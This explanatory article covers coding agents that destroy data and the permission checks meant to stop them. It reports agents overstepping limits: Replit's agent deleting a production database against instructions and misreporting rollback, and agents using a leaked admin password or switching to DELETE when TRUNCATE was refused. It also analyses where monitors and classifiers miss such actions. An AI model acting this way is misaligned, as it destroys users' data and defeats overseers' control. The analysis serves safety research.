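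In PostgreSQL, a table can have subtables that inherit its structure. An early edition of PostgreSQL's *DELETE* explains that a delete also applies to the subtables unless the statement includes `ONLY`.

### Emptying whole tables and collections

`TRUNCATE orders` empties the table without testing individual rows, and `DROP TABLE orders` removes the table itself. Both are easier to review than a bulk delete because neither takes a filter. An approver who knows the commands can tell that every row will go, even without knowing how many there are. But in PostgreSQL, `TRUNCATE orders CASCADE` also empties every table with a foreign key to `orders`, including those whose foreign keys would have blocked an ordinary delete.

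MongoDB stores records as documents in collections, its equivalent of tables. An empty filter matches every document, so `deleteMany({})` empties the whole collection. Programs can produce an empty filter by accident, because some client libraries can be set to drop fields that have no value. With that setting, `deleteMany({customerId: id})` becomes `deleteMany({})` whenever `id` is undefined, much as an empty shell variable turned Steam's path into the root directory.

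### Migration tools and the Replit case

Some calls that empty a database contain no SQL. Many developers keep a description of their tables in the project's code and use a migration tool to make the database match it. If the description no longer includes a column, the tool may drop that column from the database, along with its value in every row. Some tools also have a command that deletes all the data and recreates the tables, such as `prisma migrate reset`.

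Developers use reset commands on test databases, where the contents don't matter. The command often doesn't name the database, because the tool reads the address from a settings file or an environment variable. The same command can therefore reset a test database on one machine and the live one on another.

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted SaaStr's production database, probably by running a migration command. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had written in an instruction file that the agent must not make any more changes without explicit permission. heise's *Artificial intelligence* quotes Lemkin's screenshots, in which the agent explained that it ran `npm run db:push` without permission after the database "appeared empty". Analytics India Magazine adds that the agent had assumed the push would be safe.

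The command `npm run db:push` contains no table name or row count. It runs whatever command the project's settings list under `db:push`, which on Replit was probably drizzle-kit, a migration tool the company still uses. According to heise, Replit at the time used one database for preview, testing and production, so a command suited to development could reach live data. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* puts the loss at records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

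The agent's explanation doesn't fully make sense, though. If the database already appeared empty before the push, either the agent had queried the wrong place or something had removed the data earlier. Tianzhou (2026) writes in *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* that the push dropped every table, but the post relies on the agent's own account and appears on the blog of Bytebase, which sells database tools.

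That account was wrong about the rollback. The Stack found that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. It also noted that Lemkin hadn't published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. The push is the best-supported explanation, but the public evidence doesn't rule out an earlier command.

Fortune reports that Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now can't modify a production database. However, when the user publishes an app, Replit applies any structural changes from the development database to production, including deleted columns and tables. An agent that deletes a column in development can therefore still cause production to lose that column's data once the user publishes.

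### What agents did on nine database engines

Kaya and colleagues compared the data before and after every trial, so they didn't have to rely on the agent's account. In at least a fifth of the trials that caused damage, the agent left no usable report of the damage, mostly because it ran out of turns.

The researchers develop LibreDB Studio, an open-source database tool, and sell a commercial product. They funded the study themselves, disclosed the connection and published their records. The study did not include their own agent, but every agent in it used an object-listing tool built on LibreDB Studio's code.

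In one part of the study, which involved no AI, the researchers scripted 22 mistakes, such as dropping a table or deleting from production instead of staging, and ran them on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. One mistake, a delayed deletion, didn't apply to these engines. With no backup prepared, 17 of the other 21 permanently destroyed protected rows on PostgreSQL, as did 18 on each of MySQL and MariaDB. Only 17 mistakes applied to SQLite, and 15 of them permanently destroyed protected rows. Only one mistake, dropping a table in a transaction that was then rolled back, had different results on different engines.

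The researchers then repeated the mistakes with the minimum backup that each vendor documents, and recovered every protected row on all four engines. They made each backup just before the mistake, with no ordinary writes in between, so the result confirms that the vendors' instructions work. A real company would usually have data newer than its last backup, which it could lose. On MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the data did not remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created.

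In the other part, six small open-weight models acted as agents in 9,468 trials on nine engines. Five had 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the sixth had 35 billion but used only about 3 billion at a time. Each agent had up to 15 turns, in which it could list the database's contents, run statements and file a report. The main comparison used four of the models and twelve tasks, eight of which contained a hazard not mentioned in the prompt.

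The next table counts the trials, out of 432 in each setup, that permanently destroyed protected rows. "Default" means the engine as it comes, and "restricted" means an account with only the permissions the work needs. The "original rows" columns exclude trials that destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table.

| Engine | Default, any protected rows | Default, original rows | Restricted, any protected rows | Restricted, original rows |
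|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ClickHouse | 17 | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| MongoDB | 30 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenSearch | 47 | 14 | 16 | 13 |
| Kafka | 49 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Valkey | 57 | 48 | 1 | 0 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 21 | 22 | 21 |
| MySQL | 66 | 31 | 30 | 29 |
| SQLite | 67 | 27 | No user accounts | No user accounts |

The agents were no more careful on Cassandra, where they destroyed protected rows in 62 of the default trials, but the engine's automatic snapshots restored all of those rows. Cassandra takes no snapshot before a row delete or an update, however. ClickHouse can restore a dropped table, by default for eight minutes, but not rows that a `DELETE` removed. On these two engines, a bulk delete can therefore do more lasting harm than dropping the table. The researchers tested recovery only seconds after the damage, so a ClickHouse user who noticed the damage later could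 have lost more.

Most of the 215 default trials that destroyed only the backup copy came from a cleanup task that listed the five tables the application used, not including the backup, and told the agent to remove anything else. Protected rows were permanently lost in 158 of 324 cleanup trials, and in 154 of those the only loss was the backup copy. It's hard to call this a mistake, since the agent did what the prompt said, but a careful person might have asked about a table called `orders_backup`.

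In another prompt, the agent read that the disk was 95% full and that it should free space at once. Of 324 trials, 114 ended in permanent data loss. The agents often chose to delete the backup copy or the audit log, a record of who did what.

The task closest to the orders example, a 10% increase on Turkish orders, ended in permanent loss in only 12 of 324 trials, none of them on PostgreSQL or MySQL. In one of the 12, on ClickHouse, the agent had only renamed the table and left every row intact. These agents seem to have written the filter fairly well, since every fiftieth row was protected and an update to all the orders would almost certainly have been detected. But the task used a simple, clearly named set of rows, and a small error in the filter could have gone undetected if it missed every protected row. The agents did worse at deciding which tables nobody needed.

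The measure missed some losses of this kind. One task asked the agent to fix a nightly revenue report that failed because five orders had negative totals. In 19 of 612 trials across both permission setups, the agent deleted production orders without touching a protected one.

Agents could do wide damage even on engines they used poorly. On Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, they completed only 8% to 26% of ordinary tasks under the default setup. Yet on the tasks with hazards, they permanently destroyed protected rows in 17% of trials on Kafka and 19% on Valkey, about as often as on PostgreSQL. Emptying a database can take a single word, while changing one record takes some knowledge of the data and the query language.

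These percentages are less precise than they would be with 9,468 independent trials, because each engine had only twelve tasks in three wordings and repeat runs almost always ended the same way. The researchers' handling of MySQL's log and Valkey's layout may also have raised the losses on those engines. They added the count of original rows after seeing the first results.

The choice of models is the biggest limit on applying the study's results to commercial coding agents. All the models ran on one laptop, and none was a frontier model. The default loss rate ranged from 3% to 17% among the four main models, about as wide a spread as between engines. A stronger model might well do better at these tasks, but the study found no sign that size alone helped. In a smaller comparison of three Qwen models, the largest lost protected rows in 13% of trials and the smallest in 12%.

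### Why an account that can't drop a table can still empty it

The restricted accounts followed least privilege, a common security principle of granting an account only the permissions its work requires. In SQL, a permission covers an operation on a table, such as deleting from `orders`. Some engines can also restrict which rows an account may change, but an ordinary permission doesn't limit how many. A shop's application may need to delete a single order, and the permission that allows this also allows `DELETE FROM orders`, which deletes every order. The application never needs to drop the table, so an administrator can withhold `DROP` without breaking anything.

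One study used scripted mistakes on PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB to compare restricted accounts with a denylist, which blocks statements matching certain patterns.

| Scripted mistake | Cases | Stopped by restricted account | Stopped by denylist | Stopped by both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping tables or other objects | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Changing the structure of a table | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
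| Mass delete | 12 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Mass update | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Running a staging cleanup on production | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The denylist's perfect score on mass updates means little, because the same people wrote the list and the mistakes in the same week. The scripted updates had no filter, and the list included a rule against updates without one. Three of the four faulty deletes in the orders example have a `WHERE` clause, so a rule that checks only for a missing `WHERE` would not catch them.

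Restrictions on the live agents worked better when they blocked the operation that had caused the harm. On Valkey, most losses of original rows came from commands that empty whole databases, which the restricted account couldn't run. Those losses fell from 48 trials to none. On PostgreSQL they stayed at 21 trials, because the agents had mostly used deletes that both accounts allowed. The restricted account mainly saved the backup copy there.

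Roughly half of PostgreSQL's 21 trials and a third of MySQL's 31 came from a task in which the researchers had planted a malicious instruction in the data. Those deletes weren't ordinary errors, so the number of ordinary errors that got past the permissions is smaller than the table's totals.

Restricted agents also looked for other ways to finish the job. The researchers had left an administrator's password in one of the production tables. Agents saw it in 106 restricted trials and used it in 24, mostly to change a table's structure as the task required. Two of those 24 trials ended in permanent loss.

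The disk-space task required no password. After the engine refused a `TRUNCATE` or a `DROP`, the agent deleted rows from the same table with `DELETE` in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. In PostgreSQL, `DELETE` doesn't by itself return disk space to the operating system, so the agent may have destroyed rows in some of these trials without freeing any space.

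## Why reviewing one call at a time misses the scale

A database account that is allowed to delete one order can usually delete all of them, so permissions don't determine how many rows an agent should change. That decision is left to whatever reviews the call before it runs, which may be a person, a text-matching rule or a permission classifier. These reviewers work mainly from the text of the call and don't normally receive a count of the rows it would affect.

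### A person reading an approval prompt

An approval prompt shows the user a command but usually not how many files or rows it will change. To find out, the user usually has to leave the prompt, open a second terminal and run a query there.

Uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 public reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues analyzed. In one example they reproduce, a user had asked Codex to replace a word in a single file. The prompt displayed a script that checked whether the file existed, edited it with `sed` and searched for the result. It also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, which edits files in place. A user who accepted would also approve later `sed -i` edits, however many files they changed.

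Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners' decisions on permission requests depended on the scope and risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. But a prompt that shows only `rm -r data/` gives them little evidence about scope.

Many people also stop reading permission prompts closely, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic measured this in a study it published in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. In auto mode, a permission classifier replaces most of the prompts.

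A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. These figures imply that 110 got past both. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each session contained only one dangerous prompt, so the drop comes from comparing different sessions, not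 from tracking one person as they tired.

The study is better evidence about attention than about scale. The commands were visibly dangerous, so a tester who read carefully could have refused them without knowing anything about the disk. A command with hidden scale gives the reader less information, so people would presumably do no better with it. But the testers had none of their own work at risk, and a developer with a production database open might read more carefully.

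Anthropic was also testing its own product, in an article explaining why it was making that product the default. The article doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a reviewer that blocked every command would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones.

Anthropic's usage data are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in a thousand were dangerous.

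Claude can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. Some users surely just prefer a different design, so this figure doesn't measure how often they catch danger. Still, it suggests that people push back more when they read a description of the whole job. A user who reads a plan to delete the artifacts of every closed ticket at least knows that the deletion will be broad, but may not know whether there are forty such tickets or forty thousand.

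Often the user sees no permission prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands to run without asking. Many of these rules allow a whole interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. Zhong and colleagues found that automatic approval by the user was a factor in 80 of their 290 reports.

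Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so those who approved calls by hand may have been doing riskier work.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, found similar habits. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, which may be because heavy users both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. The researchers recruited participants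 through social media and a paid survey platform, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached. Reviewing actions one at a time therefore worked badly, but it still blocked more overreach than policies that participants wrote in advance.

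### Rules that match text

A text rule compares a command with a pattern, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Most harnesses come with some text rules. Zhong and colleagues counted about 150 in Claude Code, 122 in VS Code Copilot, 120 in Codex, 75 in Gemini CLI, 10 in OpenCode and none in Cursor.

Rules that match a shell command's text avoid reviewer fatigue, but they can't measure the command's scale. To do that, they would have to expand the wildcards, run any nested commands and follow every script that the command starts, which would mean running or simulating the command.

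Zhong and colleagues presented their study at SOSP 2026, an operating systems conference. They collected 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from GitHub, covering 13 harnesses. Of the reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 describe a flaw without showing any harm. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label the full set and reviewed its work.

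In 52 reports, a filter checked the command string when the problem was the command's effect. No list of forbidden commands is complete, because many different commands can have the same effect. A single command can also have many different effects. These reports may overlap with the 50 in which the agent went beyond its task.

Among the incidents and attacks where the outcome for the data was known, 40% caused permanent loss (23% total and 17% partial). Another 29% took the user considerable effort to repair, and 31% were easy to undo. People are probably more likely to report a loss they couldn't repair, so the share of permanent losses in everyday use may be lower.

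Adding more rules doesn't solve the problem. In the `make clean` example from Wu, Chen and colleagues, the same command is harmless in one project and destroys the source code in the other, so a rule that always allows it or always blocks it will be wrong in one of them. A rule that asks the user only shows them the same command, which doesn't indicate what it will do.

Wu, Chen and colleagues tested this on a larger scale while evaluating Caper, which runs each command in a disposable copy before deciding on it. They built 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. They paired each task with one that had the same request and command but a harmless tool.

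Reviewers that relied on text mostly treated the dangerous tasks and their harmless twins alike. TS-Guard, a model that scores the risk of tool calls, blocked the harmful command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and the harmless command in 8.8% of the twins. With CARE, a rule-based checker that passes unclear cases to a model, 69.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no reviewer.

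A stricter reviewer also failed to separate the dangerous tasks from their harmless twins. When the researchers gave their own approver model the full conversation but no information about effects, harm fell to 17.6% of the dangerous tasks. However, the approver also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. The researchers planted the harm in these tools, so the tasks don't show how often ordinary build scripts delete the wrong thing. A reviewer would face the same difficulty, though, if a colleague had written a careless Makefile.

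Text rules work better when the target's name shows how large it is. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists "critical paths" such as the top of the filesystem, the user's home directory, and the working directory and its parents. If Claude Code detects that an `rm` command would delete one of these, no user-written rule can approve the command in advance.

The check also covers a wildcard directly under a variable, as in `rm -rf "$DIR"/*`, because if the variable is empty, this becomes `rm -rf /*`, the command that emptied Steam users' drives. Writing `${DIR:?}` instead of `$DIR` satisfies the check. One example in the documentation uses the same kind of double-quoted inner script as the `find` command that destroyed part of The Mythic Society's archive.

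These rules use a path as a proxy for the number of files. This works for a home directory, which nearly always holds a lot that its owner wants, but not for a project directory called `data`, which could hold ten files or a million. Anthropic also warns that the check can miss commands and doesn't replace operating system limits.

### How a permission classifier decides

A permission classifier can compare a command with what the user asked for, which a fixed pattern can't do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes the steps:

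1. Claude Code allows tools that can only read, along with any commands that the user's own narrow rules permit.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review those later through version control.
3. It sends everything else, including other shell commands, to the classifier. In the first stage, the classifier gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under an instruction to lean toward blocking.
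4. If the verdict is to block, the classifier goes over the same material again in a second stage and reasons step by step before it decides.

The first stage saves compute because most calls pass it and need no reasoning. The second stage removes most false alarms. On 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's employees, the false-block rate was 8.5% with the first stage alone and 0.4% with both.

The second stage wrongly clears some actions that the first stage flags. Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real overeager actions, in which an agent tried to help but exceeded what the user had authorized. The first stage missed 6.6% of these, and the full process missed 17%.

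Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine actions. With a sample this small, the true miss rate on similar actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 52 also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they would not include a deletion that removed too many files without anyone noticing.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the history of a shared branch, but the classifier sometimes treated it as if it did. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed the problems it caused elsewhere.

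The company calls auto mode a large improvement for people who had turned off all checks and arguably a step backward for anyone who reviews every action carefully. In August, after the study with the testers, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### What the classifier doesn't receive

In Anthropic's March design, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removed the agent's explanations and the tool outputs. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code now also sends the classifier the project's instruction file but leaves out read-only lookups such as file searches.

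Anthropic removed so much for two reasons. Tool outputs can bring hostile instructions from a web page or file into the session. The agent's explanations could also lead the classifier to a bad decision, for instance if the agent claimed that the user had already agreed. When Anthropic included both kinds of text, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions.

The design can miss danger that comes from the number of items a command affects. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove some stale pods, expecting there to be about 20. The agent saves the names of the matching pods to `pods.txt`, counts the lines and gets 2,000. It doesn't notice the problem and proposes a loop that deletes every pod in the file. The classifier receives the user's request and the loop, but not the number 2,000, which appears only in a tool output.

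Counting the targets first therefore doesn't help this classifier unless the command also includes the count or the full list. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem with the identity of targets. If the user never mentioned job `abc123`, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a query or made it up.

Wu, Chen and colleagues report a case in which the information missing from the command was in the project's own code. A user asked the agent to migrate a database by running `make migrate`, and the agent proposed that command. Auto mode allowed it, and the command performed the migration but also dropped three tables. The decision is hard to fault on the text alone, because the command was word for word what the user had requested.

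Under auto mode, 62.7% of the researchers' 102 dangerous tasks ended in harm. Auto mode also blocked 3.9% of the matching harmless tasks. The researchers used an OpenAI model as the classifier and an agent from another company, so these figures are better evidence about the design than about Anthropic's own models.

Codex's reviewer, by contrast, receives relevant tool outputs and can run read-only checks to fill gaps, "but it does so rarely", according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. It could count the pods itself, or at least read the count the agent had obtained. Whether it would then object is less certain. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* that tool outputs reliably reduced misses only when the request also spelled out what the agent could change.

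### A stress test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that leave the targets unclear. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, covers four routine tasks: deleting old git branches, canceling cluster jobs, restarting services and deleting stored artifacts, such as saved experiment files.

Each chore has 32 prompts, 128 in all. They combine four levels of directness with four of breadth and two of risk. The most direct prompts are instructions to cancel a job, and the vaguest are only remarks that the job could use attention. Breadth runs from one named object to a range of ticket numbers that matches several. The targets are either in a low-impact area or in production.

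For each prompt, the researchers decided in advance which objects the agent was allowed to change. If the user asks for "my" stale jobs in a range of tickets, for example, the agent may cancel three of that user's jobs but not another person's job with one of the same ticket numbers.

In the April 2026 tests, the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, working in isolated containers with imitation tools. It attempted 253 actions that would change something. Another model, Claude Opus, compared each action with the list of permitted objects and labeled 142 unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81%, and blocked 22 of the 111 safe actions, or 20%.

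A person checked a sample of 50 labels and agreed with the labeling model on 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%, so the model's errors probably don't explain the result. The researchers' definition of what the user authorized matters more. They dropped the word "my" from the broadest prompts but still counted only the user's own objects as authorized, although some users who asked for "the stale jobs" would have meant everyone's.

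The classifier never reviewed some of the 115 misses. In 93 of the 253 actions, the agent edited files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review, and 51 of those edits were unsafe. This happened mostly because the test environment kept its records of artifacts and jobs in project files. Some real projects do keep infrastructure settings this way, but a real cluster's job list is rarely a file that an agent can edit.

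The classifier reviewed the other 160 actions. It blocked 27 of the 91 unsafe ones (30%) and 22 of the 69 safe ones (32%). Because the two rates were so close, its verdicts on these tasks were almost useless for telling whether an action was within scope.

Auto mode did make the agent slightly safer overall. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with it and 29.7% with no permission checks. The gain came entirely from service restarts, where the classifier stopped some unauthorized restarts in production. Results didn't change for branches and jobs, and got slightly worse for artifacts.

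In AmPermBench, auto mode missed 94% of the unsafe actions when the prompt named a single target, but 78% when the prompt was at its broadest. Ji and colleagues suggest that auto mode's classifier treats a command with several targets as suspicious and a command with one target as routine, without checking who owns the target.

The trend is uncertain because the mix of chores differed between levels. For job cancellation alone, the miss rates at the three broader levels were 57%, 46% and 58%, which show no trend. Even if the effect is real, the classifier was responding to targets it could read in the command. In the job and artifact tasks, the agent was allowed to change between one and three objects and had to leave four others alone. The benchmark therefore tests picking the right few objects, and no task in those two groups required the classifier to tell twenty objects from twenty thousand.

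### How 89% caught and 81% missed can both be true

The same product did very well in Anthropic's August study and very badly on AmPermBench.

| Test of auto mode | Unsafe actions | Share missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026: real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls |
| Anthropic, August 2026: dangerous commands shown to testers | 1,053 | 11% | Not reported |
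| AmPermBench, April 2026: all actions | 142 | 81% | 20% |
| AmPermBench, April 2026: only actions the classifier reviewed | 91 | 70% | 32% |

The main difference is that the commands in the August study were plainly dangerous from their text, so the classifier only had to recognize the danger. The commands in AmPermBench look ordinary. Canceling a job, for example, is out of scope only if the job belongs to somebody else or lies outside the range the user meant, and a command that contains just the job's name may not reveal either fact.

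Ji and colleagues also say their rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17% from March, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic collected accidents from ordinary work. Neither approach gives a complete picture. OpenAI evaluates its own reviewer's safety partly on synthetic cases because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous situations.

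The classifier may also have improved between April and August. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. When Yang and colleagues ran AmPermBench's tasks with Sonnet 5 as the classifier, it missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, or 54%, compared with 70% in April. The agent was also a newer model and proposed different actions, so the change in classifier may not explain the whole drop.

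What a user should expect depends on the mix of dangerous calls. Let *q* be the share of them whose danger is plain from the text. If the classifier catches 89% of those and, as in the April test, 30% of the rest, it catches this share overall:

0.89*q* + 0.30(1 − *q*)

The classifier catches 83% of all dangerous calls if nine in ten are plain, and about 60% if only half are. The 83% happens to match the 17% miss rate from March, but nobody has measured *q*, the share of dangerous calls that are plain, and the 30% catch rate for the rest comes from a single, deliberately hard benchmark.

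Some calls with hidden scale are easier to recognize as dangerous than others. A recursive delete of the home directory is plainly dangerous. A loop over a file of names gives some warning, but an `UPDATE` with a reasonable-looking filter or a `make migrate` gives hardly any. The 89% is a poor guide for calls like these last two.

### Giving the classifier some of the state

Anthropic knew about this weakness when it launched auto mode. Its March 2026 announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, says the classifier looks for mass file deletion, among other things. It also warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or when the classifier knows too little about the environment.

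The company has since given the classifier some information about the environment, so it no longer judges text alone. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, such as `git reset --hard` or `rm -rf`, Claude Code runs `git status` and reports to the classifier whether the project contains uncommitted new or changed files. Because this check is automatic, it doesn't depend on the agent to run it or report the result correctly.

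This would help prevent one of the most common losses, an afternoon of a developer's unsaved work, but it is less useful for judging scale. The documentation describes it as reporting whether there is uncommitted work, not how many files the command will delete. `git status` also normally leaves out files that the project tells git to ignore, which often include large data sets, and it doesn't cover databases or clusters.

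Anthropic's classifier now sometimes blocks a command because it lacks the state it needs to judge it. Under one default rule, it blocks a recursive forced delete such as `rm -rf "$VAR"` if nothing it receives gives the variable a value, because it can't tell what the command would delete. The agent can then try again with the actual path written out. This lets a reviewer see which path would be deleted, but not how many files are under it.

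Other default rules depend on the form of a command. The classifier blocks wildcard deletes in shared temporary directories, mass deletion in cloud storage and `terraform destroy`. It also blocks changes to a shared cluster that affect more than the resource the user named, for instance because a filter also matches other people's jobs. Rules like these may explain how it stopped the mass process kill across two thousand pods without having a count.

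The classifier will block some harmless deletions, because a wildcard that matches three stale files in a temporary directory looks the same as one that matches thirty thousand. It will block both unless the user has clearly approved the deletion.

Claude Code also lets developers attach notes for the classifier to a tool call's result. They do this with a hook, a small program that the harness runs at a fixed point, in this case after the call finishes. A team could use one to pass on the row count from an agent's `SELECT COUNT(*)`, so the classifier would have the number when the agent proposed the delete. This works only if someone has written the hook and the agent runs the count.

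## Whether agents themselves take scale into account

An agent can find out things about a command that its reviewers can't see. It usually has a shell or database connection open, so it can count rows before proposing a delete and ask the user about a number that looks wrong. If agents did this reliably, it would matter less that approval prompts and classifiers lack the count.

### What an agent sensitive to scale would do

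Let *p* be the chance that a filter is wrong, *n* the number of objects it selects and *v* the cost of each object changed by mistake. If everything a wrong filter selects is changed by mistake, the expected loss is *p·n·v*. With *p* = 0.02 and *v* = $0.50, the expected loss is one cent for a single row and $1,200 for the 120,000 orders in the shop's table.

A check is worth making when it prevents more loss than it costs. Suppose that a change carries an expected loss of one cent per row, that counting the rows costs one cent in computing and time, that asking the user costs $2 of their time, and that either check would catch any error. Counting is then worthwhile above one row, and asking above 200. An agent following this rule would change one row without checking and count before changing fifty. Before changing 120,000, it would count and then ask, unless the user had clearly requested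 a change of that size. If asking caught only half of the errors, it would be worthwhile above 400 rows.

*CASEL* (2026), which proposes a layer between an agent and its tools, uses similar reasoning to decide how much scrutiny each action gets. In its example, a search and an irreversible transfer each have a 20% chance of being wrong. A system that considers only uncertainty treats them alike, although the search is easy to repeat. An agent that double-checks only when its confidence is low has the same problem, because it may be as confident about a filter that selects 120,000 rows as about one that selects a single row.

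A count can also change *p*. Suppose the user expects to delete a few hundred orders. A correct filter would then select more than 10,000 perhaps one time in a thousand, while a wrong one might do so half the time. If the count comes back as 119,100, the chance that the filter is wrong rises from 2% to about 91%:

(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91

The expected loss is now about $54,000, and an agent that runs the delete anyway has ignored the best evidence it had.

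### One filter, one error

Expected loss leaves out how the errors are spread. If an agent edited 120,000 rows separately, with an independent 2% chance of error each time, it would spoil about 2,400 rows, almost always within 150 of that. If it used one filter for all the rows, with a 2% chance that the filter was wrong, it would spoil nothing 98% of the time and all 120,000 rows the other 2%. Both average 2,400 spoiled rows, or $1,200. But a company can budget for a steady $1,200 loss, while the filter would occasionally cost it $60,000 at once.

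"All or none" is a simplification, since the shop's delete query with the faulty join removed 31,000 orders, not the whole table. The errors still occur together, because the query applies the same faulty test to every row.

This also makes the mistakes easier to find in advance. When the always-true filter selects 120,000 orders and only 340 should be removed, 99.7% of the selected orders are ones the shop wants to keep. Looking at one or two of them would probably be enough to reveal the mistake. With separate edits, a random sample of 50 would still contain no errors more than a third of the time. Checking a few rows before running a bulk statement therefore gives an agent a lot of protection.

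### A test of vague instructions

UnderspecBench, published in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), is the most relevant experiment on whether agents grow more careful as the stakes rise. It covers 69 families of DevOps tasks (the routine work of building, releasing and running software), such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. The researchers based each family on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the behavior of a real tool.

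They wrote 32 versions of each request, 2,208 prompts in all, by varying three things:

- four levels of how clearly the user states the action
- four levels of how precisely the request identifies the target, from a unique name to phrases such as "the old one" that fit several objects
- two levels of blast radius, with the operation described as either contained or on a shared or production system

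The test covered five pairings of harness and model. OpenCode, an open-source harness, ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4. Claude Code ran the same Haiku model, and Codex ran the same Codex model. The agents worked in isolated containers without approval prompts, using real tools such as `git` where possible and imitations of heavier ones such as Kubernetes. A program compared the state before and after each run with a list of what the agent should have changed. It recorded whether the agent acted on a wrong target, and whether it went "over scope", for example by using a broader or more destructive command than the task needed.

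The table shows how the pooled results changed from the clearest or safest wording to the vaguest or riskiest. The last two columns count only runs in which the agent acted.

| What the wording varied | Agent acted | Did only the intended action | Went over scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Intended action | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
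| Blast radius | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Unclear targets caused by far the most damage. The agents tended to pick a plausible object from what they could see and act on it. A larger blast radius made almost no difference to whether they acted or how well.

The pooled action rates are weighted toward DeepSeek-v4, which supplied more of the scored runs and acted in 83% of them at both low and high blast radius. A simple average of the five model-harness pairings still shows only a small drop, from 58.0% at low blast radius to 55.9% at high. The largest drop in any pairing was five percentage points, for Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode. In the Codex harness, the same model acted slightly more often when the blast radius was high.

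The abstract reports that 55.8–67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary, but this range covers only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range was 27.0–46.3%. The ranking also depends on which runs are counted. Of all the pairings, DeepSeek-v4 had the highest rate across all runs but about the lowest among runs in which the agent acted, because it also completed many tasks correctly.

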